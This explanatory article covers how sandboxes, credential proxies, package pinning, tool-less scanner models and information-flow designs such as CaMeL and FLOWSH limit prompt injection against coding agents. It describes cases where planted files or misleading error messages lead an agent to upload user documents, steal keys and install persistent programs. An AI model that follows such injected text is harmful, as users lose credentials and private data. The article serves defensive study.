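A sandbox that limits network access can still leak data through the servers it has to allow. In one case reported to Anthropic, a planted file led Anthropic's Cowork agent to upload a user's documents to Anthropic's service under the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork needs that service to run. Anthropic now rejects uploads that don't carry the session's credential. Package installation has the same problem, since an agent that must reach GitHub to fetch source code can also reach an attacker's GitHub account.

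The surest way to protect a credential is to keep it out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub login. The proxy checks each request, for example that the agent is changing only the agreed branch, and then adds the login. On Linux, the local version can give commands a placeholder instead of a password, and a proxy substitutes the real password only in requests to permitted servers. A stolen placeholder would be useless elsewhere, but a malicious program could still misuse the account during the session, within whatever those servers allow.

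Isolating an agent can also prevent a company's security software from monitoring it, as happened with the virtual machine that contained Cowork. Anthropic offers activity logs, but acknowledges that they are not the same as live monitoring.

### The same failed run in two settings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build an AUR package and try it out. The build fails, and a misleading error message leads the agent to run a step that collects login keys, sends them to an attacker and installs a program that starts at every login. Neither the probe nor the classifier detects the attack.

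| What the harmful step attempts | Developer's own account, open network | Disposable virtual machine, no secrets, network limited to the package's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Collect keys and browser cookies | Finds the developer's own | Finds none |
| Send data to the attacker | Can use any server | Can use only permitted servers |
| Publish altered packages with a stolen token | Works until someone revokes the token | Has no token to use |
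| Start again at the next login | Survives on the developer's machine | Disappears with the virtual machine |
| Cleanup | Replace every credential and reinstall the system | Delete the virtual machine |

The model makes the same mistake with or without the sandbox, and the outcome would be the same if the package's code had done the harm without misleading the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with a 0.1% failure rate, the sandbox would not reduce the expected ten failures, but they would compromise ten disposable machines instead of ten developers' credentials.

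Some risk remains. If the virtual machine contains private source code, the attacker may be able to steal it through a permitted server. If the developer copies the finished package to their own machine, any malicious code inside it will run there with the developer's privileges.

### Package-manager measures

Package managers can block attacks that run code directly, without relying on a model. npm removed one common opportunity for malicious code to run when it stopped running install scripts by default. A PKGBUILD can't have an equivalent setting because it is itself a script.

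Pinning fixes the exact version of a dependency, usually with a checksum, so the installer fetches the same files every time. Manticore Projects' *aurscan*, a tool that checks AUR packages before they build, treats pinned downloads as routine and warns about unpinned ones. With an unpinned download, whoever controls the package index decides at build time which code the build receives. Pinning protects a project from a new malicious release, such as the altered version of Cline. It doesn't show that the pinned version is safe, and an attacker who can rewrite a recipe can pin a malicious package.

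Anthropic adds that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code address malicious code but not prompt injection. This claim is slightly too strong for pinning, which also freezes the README inside a package, though not bug reports, error logs or comments on the package's page.

A third measure is to refuse releases younger than a set age, in the hope that someone else will find an attack first. A one-week delay would have protected users from several past attacks. The altered Cline release was available for about eight hours and the tampered Claude Code extension for about 11. Three malicious browser packages stayed on the AUR for roughly 46 hours in July 2025, according to Manticore Projects. The same delay would not have protected users from codexui-android, which stole login tokens for about a month.

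For the AUR, the waiting period would have to start from the latest change to the recipe, since the attackers in June took over old packages. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so users need a way to make exceptions. It works only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime.

### Letting one model read and another act

A user can have a model with no tools check a PKGBUILD, instead of an agent with a terminal. aurscan does this after yay or paru downloads the build files and before makepkg runs them.

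aurscan first applies fixed rules that recognise known attacks. A model then answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the files, such as whether they access credentials, and cites its evidence. Ordinary code turns the answers into a verdict. A single critical finding makes the package malicious, and a lesser warning makes it suspicious. The model can't overrule certain findings from the fixed rules. If the model fails or returns an unreadable answer, aurscan blocks the build until the user overrides it.

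Injected text can still mislead a model that only reads build files. aurscan tells its model to treat a claim that a package is safe as a sign of malice, but the model has to process the claim to do so, and it could still be persuaded that a malicious package is safe. The user might then build that package. The model has no tools for running commands or sending files, so a successful injection can only produce a wrong verdict. Whoever acts on that verdict can still apply other safeguards, such as building in a sandbox.

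This separation is easy to undo. aurscan can use Claude Code or Codex as its reader, and both normally have a terminal, so the protection depends on starting them with their tools switched off. The reader may also pass on injected instructions in a free-text summary to an agent that acts on it. Anthropic warns that this is worse when the acting agent trusts the summary more than the original file.

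aurscan also misses whatever it doesn't read. It doesn't open the upstream software that a recipe downloads, so a malicious setup.py inside that software goes unseen. Checking only the PKGBUILD would not be enough either. In August 2026 the PKGBUILD for a package called xsnow was clean and the malicious code was in its install script, which aurscan does read.

Manticore Projects ran the fixed rules on all 111,018 packages then on the AUR. The rules flagged three, each of which downloads and runs an official installer. Earlier versions had wrongly labelled 32 packages malicious in one test and 195 in another. These figures measure the rules' false alarms, not how many attacks the model catches. A scan costs two to four cents in the project's printed examples, although the project promises well under one cent elsewhere in its documentation.

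Arch's users had already debated the idea. On May 29, 2026, Ayesh (2026), in *AUR vetting process using LLM models*, proposed that a language model check every AUR submission and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Several people on the mailing list liked the idea. The objections were mostly practical:

- Running a model on every submission would be expensive, and one donor didn't want their money to go to large technology companies.
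- Arch prefers to host its own infrastructure, which makes an outside AI service an unlikely choice.
- The same file might get different verdicts, and too many false alarms could exhaust the volunteers who review them.
- Attackers could use prompt injection against the model.

Borna Punda replied to the last point that, at worst, attackers would get past the filter and submit packages as they already could. That holds as long as nobody relaxes other checks because of the filter, but a reviewer who trusts a "safe" verdict might look less closely.

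The strongest alternative was a set of simple rules, which a participant called DrasLorus suggested with that spring's attacks in mind. The rules would freeze a package for review if someone adopted it and then added dependencies, or if a change added a known means of attack, such as a download from npm. They would probably have caught the first phase of the June campaign but might have missed the third, in which the attackers disguised the command.

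After that campaign began, Thomas Stromberg's *AUR package scanning with Atomdrift* offered Arch a scanner that uses small models running on ordinary hardware. He suggested that the AUR could delay publishing an update according to its risk score. One user found that the results for running programs changed a lot from day to day as the models were updated, and that the scanner rated the games platform Steam "100% hostile". The scanner also flagged itself. Stromberg acknowledged that the project was unfinished. Such false alarms would do less harm if they led to a delay rather than a ban, since a legitimate package would only arrive late.

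### Designs that track where data came from

A more ambitious approach lets a model read untrusted data but prevents that data from influencing certain actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known example, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that nothing the second model reads can change the steps.

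Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker could still change the data used in them, such as the address an email goes to. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Before each tool call, ordinary code checks these labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, with comparable task performance, in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments.

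CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which follows data as a system combines and copies it. Anything derived from an untrusted input becomes untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A policy can then permit an important action only if the decision to take it depends only on trusted inputs, and permit sending data only to people allowed to read it.

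These designs suit tools with predictable effects. An email always has a recipient and a message, which the system can check before sending it. A shell command can start other programs and read any number of files, so its effects may be unclear until it runs. Kim and colleagues designed FLOWSH for this problem. It runs each command in a sandbox and records what the command reads. It holds file changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy check or the user approves them. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take them back.

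FLOWSH needed fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but it also completed fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. On 17 office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer, and its completion rate was 7.9 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. Nineteen cases are few, but FLOWSH's design doesn't rely on the model to resist injection.

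CaMeL is still poorly suited to installing an unfamiliar package. Its planning model would have to choose the steps before anything had read the build instructions, and those steps couldn't change in response to an unexpected error message. Treating the whole build as one fixed step would prevent injection through text, but the package's code would still run inside that step.

FLOWSH can handle an unexpected error, but everything in an AUR recipe comes from an untrusted source. Under a strict policy, installing even a harmless package on the real system would need approval. The user would get fewer and more informative requests, but would still have to decide whether to trust the package.

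### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect some prompt injections to keep succeeding. In the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, because a language model doesn't separate data from instructions. He recommends limiting the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

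Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI was more optimistic about reducing the risk by finding new attacks and training models against them, and its later models' low failure rates support that optimism. By March 2026, OpenAI also recommended that developers limit the harm a successful attack can do. For example, ChatGPT checks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either blocks them or asks the user.

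Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and that developers should contain the agent first and steer its behaviour second. Claude Code's defaults don't follow that order. Auto mode, which relies on models to judge text and commands, is on for most individual users, while the sandbox is off. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no credentials within reach.

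None of the three has proved that a model can't learn to resist every injection. Their claim is about the model's behaviour. The system around the model can still guarantee that a successful injection won't cause a particular kind of harm. If an agent has no access to a login key, for example, no injected text can make it reveal that key.
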